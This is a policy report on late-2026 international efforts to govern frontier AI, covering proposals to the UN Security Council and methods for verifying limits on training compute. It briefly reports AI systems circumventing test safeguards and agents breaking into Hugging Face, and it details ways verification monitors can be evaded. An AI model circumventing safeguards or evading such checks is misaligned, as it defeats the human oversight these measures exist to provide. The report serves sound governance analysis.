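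The British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, agreed with AI company leaders who, he said, were telling governments in stark terms that "it cannot be left to them to prevent disaster". He promised that Britain would make the control of AI central to its G20 presidency in 2027 and seek a single set of global standards. He also argued that countries would get AI's full benefits only once regulation was in place, which is nearly the opposite of Helberg's view.

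The G20 is a forum of large economies that includes the United States, China and the European Union. It works by consensus and cannot make law, but it has produced standards before. At a 2009 summit in London, its leaders set up the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates rules for banks. The board's standards have no legal force until national regulators adopt them, and many have. Britain's plan could work similarly for testing AI. This approach would be much less suitable for a ban, because a government that disliked the ban could choose not to adopt it.

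A group of mostly European leaders had already gone further on 21 September, when the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, and the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched an appeal to keep the most advanced models under human control. Twenty-two leaders from 20 countries had joined at the launch, including those of Denmark, Iceland, Estonia, Latvia and the Netherlands, according to *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). A day later, Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, put the total at 21 countries and the European Commission.

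The leaders based their appeal on recent events in which AI systems circumvented the safeguards around their tests and exploited vulnerabilities, according to the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reports that they want mandatory safety testing, shared incident reporting and possibly a UN-backed institution to oversee frontier models. AFP described the measures they sought as binding in The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026).

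Much of this matches what Bengio told the Council, but it came two days earlier and so was not a reply to him. Neither the United States nor China joined, so the signatories could make rules for companies that sell in their markets, but not for a model that an American or Chinese company uses only at home. In *Statement* (2026), Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, the campaign group that published the open letter Bengio signed in March 2023, welcomed the calls for pacing and coordination and added that the urgency required practical solutions.

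### The European Union, Canada and Germany

Von der Leyen said in Strasbourg on 16 September that she would invite the largest AI companies to discuss how the EU could "support ongoing industry efforts to pace the frontier". Her wording leaves the initiative with the companies, which is surprisingly mild for the head of an institution that already enforces binding rules on general-purpose AI. But the Commission added its name to the leaders' call a few days later.

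Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, was in the audience, and AFP noted that he had repeatedly talked about working with the EU on AI safety. In June, at the G7 summit in Évian, France, he had also agreed that the United States could lead a coalition to shape international rules for AI, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*.

The German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, was more interested in access. He hoped for close coordination with the American government because he thought every country should be able to benefit from the new technologies, according to The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026). The leaders at Évian were discussing a scheme to give "trusted partners", either countries or companies, broader access to advanced models, partly to strengthen the partners' defences against cyberattacks.

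Canada and Germany therefore want the most capable American models soon, but they also want AI to develop more safely, which Bengio thinks requires more time. These aims are hard to combine, and funding LawZero lets the two governments avoid choosing between them for now. They spend some money but give up none of their access to the American models, and if the research succeeds, they will have helped create an alternative.

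### The UN Secretary-General

António Guterres came closest of the officials to Bengio's programme. On 24 November he asked for common baselines for frontier AI, common methods to evaluate and verify its risks, and a multilateral framework backed by credible, independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He wanted to hold AI makers to account as governments had done in aviation, medicine and nuclear energy, the same three industries Bengio named in September.

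Bengio's demands concern how companies build AI, but Guterres treated its military uses as part of the same problem. He called for urgent negotiations on a legally binding instrument on lethal autonomous weapons, and said that only humans should ever decide to use nuclear weapons.

The UN Secretary-General can propose a framework, but member states have to agree to it. His second term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will decide how hard to press for these ideas.

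### What Altman and Amodei asked of the Council

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the Council that companies should not build a system unless they can provide strong evidence that they can align it, monitor it and keep it safe. This is close to Bengio's demand that developers prove safety before training. Altman also asked for common standards for measuring capabilities and assessing risks, and for fast, accurate ways to report and classify incidents. Under his proposal, governments, technical experts and operators of critical infrastructure would share information about new threats through secure channels, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026).

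He argued for involving governments on democratic grounds, saying that the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone". He added that rival countries had cooperated before when faced with a powerful new technology, according to BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). He was probably thinking at least partly of nuclear weapons. It is unclear from accounts of his speech who would judge whether a company's evidence was strong enough. If companies judged their own evidence, they would be in much the same position as today.

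Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, was more specific. He warned that people could misuse AI, especially to make biological weapons, and that developers could lose control of it if its capabilities grow faster than their ability to manage them. He proposed three areas where states could agree.

He began with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Nearly all states have already renounced those weapons under the 1972 convention, so they would give up very little by agreeing, but this also limits what the ban would achieve. The ban would also cover only the use of AI, so a company could still build a model able to help with such a weapon, whereas Bengio's ban would apply to building the model.

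The second area was evaluation and verification, so that states could assess what frontier models can do and check that others are keeping their commitments. This probably matters most, because a government that cannot examine its rival's models has little reason to restrain its own. Amodei was asking for the means of enforcing limits before anybody had agreed on them, which is also the order in which the IAEA developed.

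For the third, he proposed common global standards for testing models for loss of control and misuse, and a system for notifying other states of incidents that affect global security. He, Altman and Bengio want much the same thing here, but they differ more over what happens when a model fails its test. Under Bengio's scheme the developer would not get a licence, whereas a testing standard alone does not stop anyone from training or releasing a model.

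Delangue agreed that incidents should be more public. He asked for mandatory sharing of full agent traces, the step-by-step records of what an agent did, so that others could learn from an attack. This would go further than the incident reports Bengio wants, since a trace could show outsiders exactly how an agent got through a barrier. It could also reveal trade secrets or give attackers ideas.

He thought the biggest risk was an imbalance in who has powerful AI, both between attackers and defenders and between a few companies or countries and everybody else, and he proposed more open-source AI as the remedy. He also warned against letting fearful stories and science-fiction imagery drive decisions. Hugging Face runs a platform for sharing models, so it stands to gain from openness, but its experience in July supports him on one point, that defenders need capable tools too. A licensing system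 that restricted frontier models to a few approved companies would need another way to give defenders access.

### The companies' standards body and Amodei's plan for legislation

The companies had made a different offer at the G7 summit in June, when Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed that the United States lead a coalition to shape AI rules, and Altman suggested an international forum for testing. The coalition would have overseen access to the most powerful models and excluded China, according to the trade publication PYMNTS. The summit produced no binding commitments. In September Amodei told the Security Council, where China has a permanent seat, that no nation could manage AI alone. The two positions are compatible if the coalition is only a first step, but Fu's complaint about cliques is easier to understand given the June proposal.

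By mid-September OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun working to create a standards body, AFP reported. The Brookings Institution, a Washington research organisation, had recommended conditions for such an offer in June. Its *G7 should accept AI standards offer but make it enforceable* argues that government and civil society should help set the standards, and that there must be a way to enforce them.

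The history of American nuclear power partly supports both the companies and Brookings. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects its members' plants and rates them. A poor rating can raise a plant's insurance costs, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can still shut the plant down. The institute has a good reputation, but it has always had a regulator behind it. An AI standards body whose members could ignore its findings would be much weaker.

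On 30 November Amodei went beyond voluntary standards and outlined American legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). It would require frontier AI companies to assess their risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside the company. The government could block risky training. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Companies now use their models to speed up their own research, and the wait would give people time to examine each model first. Amodei still opposes a general pause.

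Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, had called the plan "regulatory capture". This means regulation that ends up serving the companies it is meant to restrain. Anthropic can afford lawyers, testers and resident evaluators more easily than a new competitor, so rules that raise everyone's costs might protect its position.

This is a fair concern about compulsory assessments, particularly if they apply to small companies. It is less convincing as an objection to the waiting period and the power to block training, which would mostly restrict the companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic. Sacks's objection seems stronger against the standards body, because the leading companies would write the tests that their competitors might later have to pass. In either case, much depends on who appoints the evaluators and how large a model must be before the rules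 apply.

On 18 September, subscribers to their chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors. According to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026), Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said safety work need not wait for one.

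American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce, because customers then get less or pay more. Executives can separately call a slowdown wise without agreeing to one, so the subscribers will need to show more than similar public statements. The suit could still make companies cautious about coordinating. That strengthens Bengio's argument that the world should not count on companies to slow down by themselves, since waiting because the law requires it is legally much safer for a company than waiting because its competitors have promised to do the same.

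### How the offers compare with Bengio's demands

| Proposal | Who would decide | What would be binding | Who would check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio's speech | Governments, with independent experts judging safety | A ban that includes states; licences, insurance and incident reports for companies | Independent experts, before training and before deployment |
| Altman's speech | Governments, through democratic processes | Common standards, with no reported penalty | Not specified |
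| Amodei's speech | States, by agreement | Narrow bans and common standards for testing | States, through shared methods of evaluation |
| Amodei's November plan | The US government | Assessments, outside testing and a waiting period | Outside testers and evaluators inside companies |
| The companies' standards body | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at first | Nothing, unless members or governments make it so | Not yet settled |
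| The leaders' call | Governments, perhaps with a UN-backed institution | Safety testing | Not yet settled |

Of the companies' offers, Amodei's November plan is the closest to Bengio's licence. It is more practical in one respect, because evaluators working inside a company could notice trouble during training, while Bengio's experts would need some way to see what happens between their two checks.

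But a company that needs a licence must wait for approval, while under Amodei's plan, as he outlined it, a company could apparently proceed unless the government blocked it. The difference would be small under an alert and well-staffed regulator, but large under an administration whose president thinks the danger is a hoax.

The companies also ask for more at home than abroad. Amodei's plan would let the American government stop a training run, but his proposals to the Security Council contained no limit on training. Perhaps he thought rival states would accept nothing stronger, and he may well be right. But if Congress passed his plan and other countries did nothing, American companies could again say that their restraint only helps their competitors. None of the companies' proposals includes a ban like Bengio's that would apply to all countries, or compulsory liability insurance.

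### What governments had adopted by December 2026

The Security Council meeting was a briefing and produced no binding decision. The leaders' call is a political appeal with no legal force. Amodei's plan was only days old at the start of December, and Congress had not enacted it.

A year earlier, the UN General Assembly resolution that created Bengio's scientific panel also set up the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. All countries can take part in the dialogue, which met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026 under co-chairs from El Salvador and Estonia, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US China divide*. Like the panel, the dialogue cannot order governments to do anything. China has sponsored a World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, which Fu described to the Council as the first intergovernmental organisation for AI. The United States and China also agreed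 on a dialogue and a channel for AI incidents.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened a binding treaty on AI for signature in 2024. The treaty concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and does not limit how capable a model may be.

Among the laws in force, the EU's AI Act comes closest to Bengio's demands. Since August 2025 it has required developers of the largest general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. But developers do not need a licence before training, and they carry out much of the assessment themselves. In July 2026 the EU postponed the Act's separate duties for high-risk uses of AI to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's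 *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). A California law passed in 2025 requires large frontier developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents to the state.

China also has binding rules. According to Chronicle.lu, they cover algorithms and training data and require labels on AI-generated content. Companies must also register many generative AI services with the authorities before offering them to the public. These rules focus largely on content. The AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, which Chinese authorities released on 14 September, covers safety risks more broadly but consists of recommendations, according to Zhang.

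In 2026, the US and Chinese governments could both keep a model from the public, the US through export controls and informal pressure and China through registration. Neither required companies to get permission before starting a training run. OpenAI did not need a licence to train and test the agents that broke into Hugging Face, and it still would not have needed one in December.

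## Whether limits on AI could be verified

If states agreed to limit AI, inspectors would first have to know what to look for. Nuclear inspectors cannot account for every gram of material, so the IAEA decided how large a loss matters and how quickly inspectors have to detect it.

### How much matters, and how soon

Nuclear inspectors use a unit that the IAEA (2022) calls a significant quantity. It is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, which could be enough to make a first bomb. *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* explains that these amounts allow for what a bomb-maker would lose in processing and are not the same as critical masses, the amounts that sustain a chain reaction.

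The IAEA's time limit for detecting diverted nuclear material should roughly match the time a state would need to turn that material into the nuclear parts of a bomb, according to *Adequacy of IAEA’s Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*. The IAEA assumes that the state has already built and tested all the other parts. In practice, inspectors aim to detect the loss of separated plutonium within a month, of plutonium in spent fuel within three months, and of low-enriched uranium within a year.

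For AI, the counterpart of the significant quantity would be an amount of computation, and the time limit would be the length of a training run. But the plutonium figure rests on physics and on bombs that several countries have built, whereas nobody knows how much computation makes a model dangerous. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares four proposals that would ban training above a fixed amount of computation. MIRI's draft sets the limit at 10²⁴ operations, another proposal at 10²⁵, and the other two at 10²⁷, a thousand times MIRI's figure.

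### A training run in numbers

A common rule of thumb gives the computation in a training run:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × word-pieces read

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and word-pieces are the fragments of text it learns from. For each word-piece, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to calculate how to adjust the parameters.

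Training a model with 10¹² parameters on 2 × 10¹³ word-pieces therefore takes about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. This is realistic for frontier AI, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that the largest runs have probably passed 10²⁶. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, performs 4 × 10¹⁹ a second and would finish in 3 million seconds, or about 35 days.

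An inspector could see much of this training run. The chips alone would cost around $3 billion at 2025 prices. They would draw about 100 megawatts and use some 84 gigawatt-hours over the run, roughly what 8,000 American homes use in a year. The building would need heavy cooling equipment. Inside, there would be logs of which programs ran. There would also be checkpoints, which are copies of the unfinished model that developers save in case something fails. But the operator writes the logs, so an inspector needs independent evidence to check them against.

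Smaller clusters are harder to detect but take longer to do the same computation. The times below assume the same speed per chip, and the last column draws on Koopmanschap and Barten.

| Chips | Time for 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations | Time for 10²⁴ operations | Visibility from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 35 days | 7 hours | Difficult to conceal |
| 10,000 | 11 months | 3 days | Satellites can usually find it, unless the owner hides it |
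| 1,000 | 9.5 years | 1 month | Cooling units look like those of a hospital or hotel |
| 100 | 95 years | 9.5 months | Fits in a 12-metre container |

How hard a limit is to verify depends heavily on where it is set. Secretly training a model as large as today's largest would require either a site that satellites can probably find or years of computing time. But a cheat could break a ban on training above 10²⁴ FLOP within a year using one container of chips, which is why MIRI wants to monitor every cluster of more than 16 chips.

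The time available for detection also differs. Monthly visits might catch the 35-day run before it ended, but not a seven-hour run. A finished model needs no conversion into a weapon, and its owner can copy it immediately, so inspectors would have to detect the run before it ended.

### Finding the chips

Nuclear inspectors check declared sites and look for undeclared ones. To find the undeclared sites, they rely on tips from national intelligence agencies and on their own analysis (*Nuclear Arms Control Verification*, 2023). Baker, Kulp and colleagues divide the work for AI in much the same way in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025).

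The basic tool would be a chip registry. A monitor would record each chip's serial number at the factory, and the chip's owner would report every sale and move until it reached a known data centre, where inspectors could count it. Koopmanschap and Barten think this is workable because so few factories make the chips. Chips that companies have already sold are harder to track. According to their paper, the research group Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner but had located the buildings that house only 15 per cent of them, in a search limited to large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further work to leave around a million unaccounted for, enough for ten clusters like the one in the example. Governments that could demand sales records would find more chips than researchers using public documents, but probably not all of them.

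*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes several ways to check that a chip is where its owner claims. Inspectors can tour a data centre by live video, which is a fairly established practice. They could ask an owner at short notice to send back randomly chosen chips, which a smuggler would no longer have. A trusted server could also send the chip a signal and time the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres away. The last two methods are new to export enforcement but need no new technology.

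Finding hidden sites is the hardest part of verification. A cluster of 10,000 chips uses about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers that look odd beside such a small building. Koopmanschap and Barten cite one small study in which software searching satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may do better, but owners can disguise sites, and Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can fully rule out hidden clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 chips. Electricity records are of limited help because smelters and cryptocurrency mines also draw a large, steady load.

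People may reveal cheating that inspections of buildings would miss. Baker and colleagues recommend whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and espionage, none of which requires new technology. How well these methods work depends on how many people know about the cheating and how loyal those people are. A frontier training run needs many skilled staff, which helps inspectors, but a government can also frighten staff into silence.

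### Watching a declared data centre

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they must find out what the chips are doing. Visits are the simplest way, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates them as deployable now. Inspectors could count the chips, compare their serial numbers with the registry and check how they are cabled together. But visits take a lot of labour and cannot be continuous, so most research concerns equipment that would stay in the building after the inspectors leave, as the IAEA's cameras and seals do.

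Some of that equipment could be in the chip itself. A chip can hold a secret key and use it to sign a record of the software it has loaded, so that an outsider can check that the record is genuine. Baker and colleagues note that some security features of this kind are already common. But Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, point out that the tamper-resistant monitoring software such schemes need does not yet exist. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimate that chips that regularly log snapshots of the model in their memory are one to five years away. *OVIG* (2026) describes signed hardware records as an important but incomplete safeguard, because researchers keep finding ways around the protections.

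Both countries might also find the chips hard to trust. An American company designs most of them, so China would be relying on an American product to report on its laboratories. The United States would have to trust those reports even though Chinese engineers had been free to take the chips apart.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to avoid that problem by putting a device on every cable between a data centre and the outside world. The device computes a hash of each piece of traffic (a short fingerprint that changes if the data changes) and sends only the hashes to the verifier. A passive optical splitter gives the operator a copy of everything the verifier receives, so the operator can confirm that no secrets are leaving with the hashes. The verifier later picks hashes at random, and the operator must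 produce the original data inside a secure facility that checks it without showing it to the verifier.

Random checks are surprisingly effective. If a fraction *p* of the records is false, the chance that *k* checks find at least one false record is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 checks give a 96 per cent chance of catching the operator, however much traffic the data centre handles. Cankaya and colleagues' device is still only a design, though they expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. It is meant to stop anyone from getting a secretly trained model out of the building, but it would not stop the training itself, and it works only if guards make sure that no other cable leads out. *If you can’t trust then verify* makes a similar proposal, called the Glass Perimeter, which is also at an early stage.

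### Recomputing samples of a run

A verifier can test a developer's account of a training run by repeating parts of it. *SciCheck* (2026) gives a procedure:

1. During the run, the developer saves checkpoints and hands over hashes of them, which commits the developer to one version of events.
2. Only after that does the verifier draw random segments of the run.
3. The developer supplies the checkpoint at the start of each segment and the data the model read next.
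4. The verifier repeats the training steps and compares the result with the checkpoint the developer claimed to have reached.

The verifier measures the gap between the two results as a share of how much the model changed during the segment, and rejects the run if any gap exceeds a set tolerance. For an international agreement, Scher and Thiergart suggest running this check in a data centre that both sides trust. Repeating a thousandth of the example run takes only 1.2 × 10²³ operations, which 1,000 chips could perform in about three and a half days.

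The tolerance is a weak point because a cheat could try to hide a small change within it. Computers round off long sums, and different chips add the numbers in different orders, so two honest runs give slightly different results. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, removed this difference by writing software that makes every machine add in the same order. They then used it to train a model with 1.6 billion parameters, and an auditor can recompute any step of the training exactly on ordinary hardware. This is a working demonstration, but the software makes training somewhat slower, and the model in the example would have about 600 times as many parameters.

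Verifiers also need to check models already in use, because an operator might claim to be answering customers' questions while secretly training a model. *DiFR* (2025) compares a model's answers with those of a trusted copy, and in tests it almost always recognised a cheaper, less precise version of the model within 300 tokens. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) predicts the exact output of four kinds of Nvidia chip, so an operator could not blame a discrepancy on rounding.

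In principle, cryptography could remove the need for the trusted data centre by letting the developer prove mathematically that the training followed the declared procedure. *OVIG* describes such proofs as still requiring too much computation for routine use on large models.

All these methods can show that a declared run was reported accurately, but not that the chips did nothing else, so verifiers also need some measure of the chips' total computation.

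### What the meters found

Every operation uses energy, which makes a power meter an obvious candidate. But Kimpson, Baker and Graham found that a meter alone is a poor guide, because the energy per operation varies with the format of the numbers, the values and the chip's settings, all of which the operator controls. Their limit on hidden work is, in words:

hidden operations ≤ (declared operations × uncertainty in energy per declared operation + uncertainty in overhead energy) ÷ energy per hidden operation

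In calculations based on measurements of Nvidia's A100 chips, a meter could not, in the worst case, rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the machine's declared capacity. (The figure can exceed one because the hidden work may use a faster number format.) This is an upper bound, but one schedule would hide at least 0.41 times the declared capacity. The upper bound fell to 0.059 when the verifier could re-run the declared work under known conditions and impose other restrictions.

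Even 0.059 leaves room for a lot of hidden computation on a big cluster. If the figure held for the example cluster, whose chips have a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ operations a second, the operator could hide about 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations in 35 days. That is a seventh of the declared run. It might be tolerable under a limit of 10²⁷, but it is 18 times the threshold for MIRI's ban. Nuclear accounting has the same weakness. At a plant that separates eight tonnes of plutonium a year, a measurement error of 1 per cent leaves 80 kilograms in doubt, or ten significant quantities. The IAEA also uses cameras, seals and surprise visits at such plants because it cannot rely on measurement alone.

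A sensor can also monitor the pattern of a chip's work instead of its amount. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a probe to the power supply of a single Nvidia H200 chip and recorded the current during permitted work. The monitor then raised an alarm when the pattern differed. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, typically within three seconds, and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours. Earlier detectors were built from examples of cheating and could miss methods not included in them. One caught only 43 per cent of training disguised in a new way.

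The monitor's weak point is the set of recordings of permitted work used to set its alarm threshold. When Kimpson mixed a little training into them, 18 samples among 340, the monitor stopped detecting one kind of hidden training and gave no sign that anything was wrong. The experiment also used only one chip and a tiny model, and it did not include an opponent who adapted to the detector. If 100,000 chips each had such a monitor with the same false-alarm rate, inspectors would face around 11,000 false alarms an hour, so a real system would have to combine evidence from many chips before anyone acted on an alarm.

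Larger trials have begun. The engineering firm Amodo says in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* that it is building a pilot that combines network taps with recomputation on a rack of H200s. Another firm, Lucid Computing, runs a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat the equipment and publishes both failures and successes. Amodo would profit from a market in verification, so the adversarial tests will be better evidence than its own optimistic claims. No method that depends on new equipment has yet been tried on a whole frontier data centre.

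### How a fixed threshold erodes

Suppose inspectors could measure computation perfectly. A fixed limit would still loosen as training methods improve. If training becomes *g* times as efficient each year, a capability that takes *C* operations today will take

*C* ÷ *g*ᵗ

after *t* years. To keep out the same models, governments would have to divide the limit by *g* every year. If they left it at some level *L* below *C*, the model would fit under it after ln(*C* ÷ *L*) ÷ ln *g* years.

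Estimates of *g* vary widely. The most recent direct measurement is in Patel and Han's *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026). They trained small models using the public methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over the period, and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient, for a combined gain of about 1.9 times a year. The International AI Safety Report gives 2 to 6 times a year. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, on the website of MIRI's technical governance team, compares real models that reached the same scores at different dates. It includes the training that follows a model's initial training on text, and gives 16 to 60 times a year, depending on the averaging.

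| Yearly gain in efficiency | What a fixed limit admits after two years | When a tenth of the chips suffice | When the 1.2 × 10²⁶ model fits under 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 times | Models that once took 3.6 times the limit | 3.6 years | 7.5 years |
| 3 times | 9 times the limit | 2.1 years | 4.4 years |
| 16 times | 256 times the limit | 10 months | 1.7 years |
| 60 times | 3,600 times the limit | 7 months | 1.2 years |

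The lowest rate is probably too low for frontier AI. Patel and Han left out the companies' private methods and all later training, and their largest runs used 10¹⁹ operations, about ten million times fewer than the example. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that some improvements help large models much more than small ones. The highest rate may be too high, since a company catching up can learn from a stronger model that already exists. MIRI's case for restricting research is also stronger if efficiency rises quickly. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates that efficiency rises several-fold a year, possibly tenfold or more, with very large uncertainty. That seems a sensible range to plan for.

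Two developments in 2026 suggest leaning towards the upper part of that range. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) reports that the company matched the open model DeepSeek V4 Pro Base with about 50 times fewer operations. The run took around half the computation of GPT-3, a model from 2020, so MIRI's draft would require approval for it but would not ban it. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculates that OpenAI's pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts unseen text, has been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. The faster fall reflects larger runs as well as better methods, so the figure is not a value of *g*, but it is a reason not to rely on old rates.

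A treaty could lower its limit on a schedule, but each reduction would cover smaller clusters, which inspectors have trouble finding. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that if efficiency keeps improving, control through compute will eventually become infeasible, for example once a single consumer chip is enough. However, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* suggests that large runs may be what reveal the best improvements. If so, a cap on large runs would also slow the efficiency gains that weaken it.

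Limits on research would slow AI progress further, but they are harder to check. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes that inspectors review training on monitored chips for forbidden new methods, but says this cannot rule out progress in secret data centres.

Governments could limit something other than compute. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested that companies adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measures. A developer could not evade a limit on loss by using a better training method, because loss measures the result of training rather than the effort put into it. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea on behalf of Anthropic but warned that loss does not account for reinforcement learning, the later stage of training by trial and error. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against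 a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities. A treaty based on loss would also require inspectors to test the model itself, which is what a company most wants to protect.

### What a count of operations misses

The gap between GPT-4o and o3 is a problem for compute thresholds too. A limit on the initial training run does not cover later training unless the rules count it separately, as MIRI's draft does. A model can also perform better without a new training run if it uses more computation on each answer. An inspector could therefore verify every training run and still underestimate what the finished models can do.

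Developers can also divide a training run among several sites that each look too small to matter. Better methods of training over slow connections make this easier. The registry is probably the best defence, since a divided run needs at least as many chips as a run in one building, and somebody has to account for all of them. Inspectors would then have to add up work across companies and countries, which is much harder than watching one data centre.

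The amount of computation used to train a model does not show what the model is for. The same number of operations can produce a model that designs medicines or one that designs pathogens, and a small specialised model might be dangerous in its own field while staying far below any threshold. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that verifying that a run stayed under a limit does not establish that the limit deals with the danger. Compute limits suit Bengio's fear of losing control of very capable general models much better than his fear of misuse, especially misuse of a model that anybody can copy.

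### The secrets that inspection exposes

A country may refuse to admit inspectors even if their inspections would be accurate. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2020) argues that the problem of monitoring explains why states keep paying for weapons when they could agree to build fewer. An agreement has to make each state's arms transparent enough to prove compliance, but not so transparent that a rival learns how to attack. If one government needs more monitoring than the other can safely allow, they cannot reach a deal, even when both would prefer one.

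The size of the gap depends on the technology. Missile silos are large, fixed and unlike anything else, so countries can count them by satellite without sending inspectors inside. Biotechnology is at the other extreme, because the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, and the factory around it is full of commercial secrets. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) study how this mix of civilian and military use affects the prospects for agreement.

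Daley places frontier AI between the two. A training cluster is as conspicuous as a missile silo, but the same chips may be used for commercial, scientific or intelligence work. He imagines a deliberately demanding agreement under which the United States and China must declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computation on covered chips, and may carry it out only with monitoring. Companies would keep records that are hard to falsify. A jointly run technical body would compare them with chip inventories and ask for access if something looked wrong. The agreement would give each government warning of what the other was training but would not cap it, so it would do much less than Bengio wants.

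Daley worries that better monitoring can make even this modest deal harder to reach. Records of chip use could show how fast a country can mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks are and how a laboratory organises its experiments. AI makes the exposure worse by helping analysts combine harmless-looking records with satellite images, job advertisements and supply data. A state that fears this exposure will share less. Its rival, now less certain, will ask for more access, which increases the original fear.

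A similar dispute went unresolved in the test-ban talks of 1963. Seismometers could not always tell an underground nuclear test from an earthquake, so the United States wanted to inspect suspicious sites. The Soviet Union, which saw inspectors as potential spies, offered three visits a year, and the United States asked for seven. Both figures were political judgements about how much doubt or exposure a government could accept, rather than technical calculations. The two sides had other disagreements too, but they never agreed on a number of inspections, and underground testing continued legally for decades.

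Opponents of that ban also had a real technical argument. A country could muffle a test by exploding the bomb in a huge underground cavity. Opponents made the most generous assumptions about how easy that would be, while supporters stressed how difficult it was. Daley expects the same dispute over AI. Supporters of a treaty could already describe the 5.9 per cent of hidden capacity in the experiments above as fairly small, while opponents could cite it as proof that the treaty is unverifiable.

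Daley proposes to slow this cycle but doubts that anyone can end it. He wants equipment that separates evidence of compliance from all other information, and he wants the inspected country to be able to audit what the inspectors kept. He proposes that both sides test methods of evasion together before negotiating positions become fixed, using agreed assumptions and publishing how uncertain the results are. He also wants monitoring during training and a quick procedure for challenges, because a discovery made after someone has copied the model comes too late to serve as a warning.

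### Why some researchers think it can work

Supporters of verification argue that cryptography can protect secrets. According to an article in Lawfare, cryptographers have spent decades developing ways to run an agreed program on private data and prove the result without revealing the data. With these methods, China could show that a run stayed within the rules without sharing the model. The hashes in Cankaya and colleagues' device apply the same principle with less computation. This weakens Coe and Vaynman's objection about the contents of a data centre. It does less to limit what a rival can infer from the building's location, size and working hours, and Daley adds that no proof can settle how much remaining risk a government should accept.

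Baker and colleagues also argue that no method has to be perfect. They describe six largely independent layers of verification: features in the chips, network taps, physical sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence. If a violation had a 30 per cent chance of escaping each of three independent layers, it would escape all three less than 3 per cent of the time. Real layers are not fully independent, since a government that prepares to deceive the sensors will probably watch its staff closely too. The argument is still sound within that limit, and nuclear inspection relies on the same principle. After a literature review and 18 interviews with experts, Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every technical obstacle they identified. They add that states could probably get around the chip and sensor layers until much more research has been done, and they limit their claims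 to operations that use thousands of chips for months.

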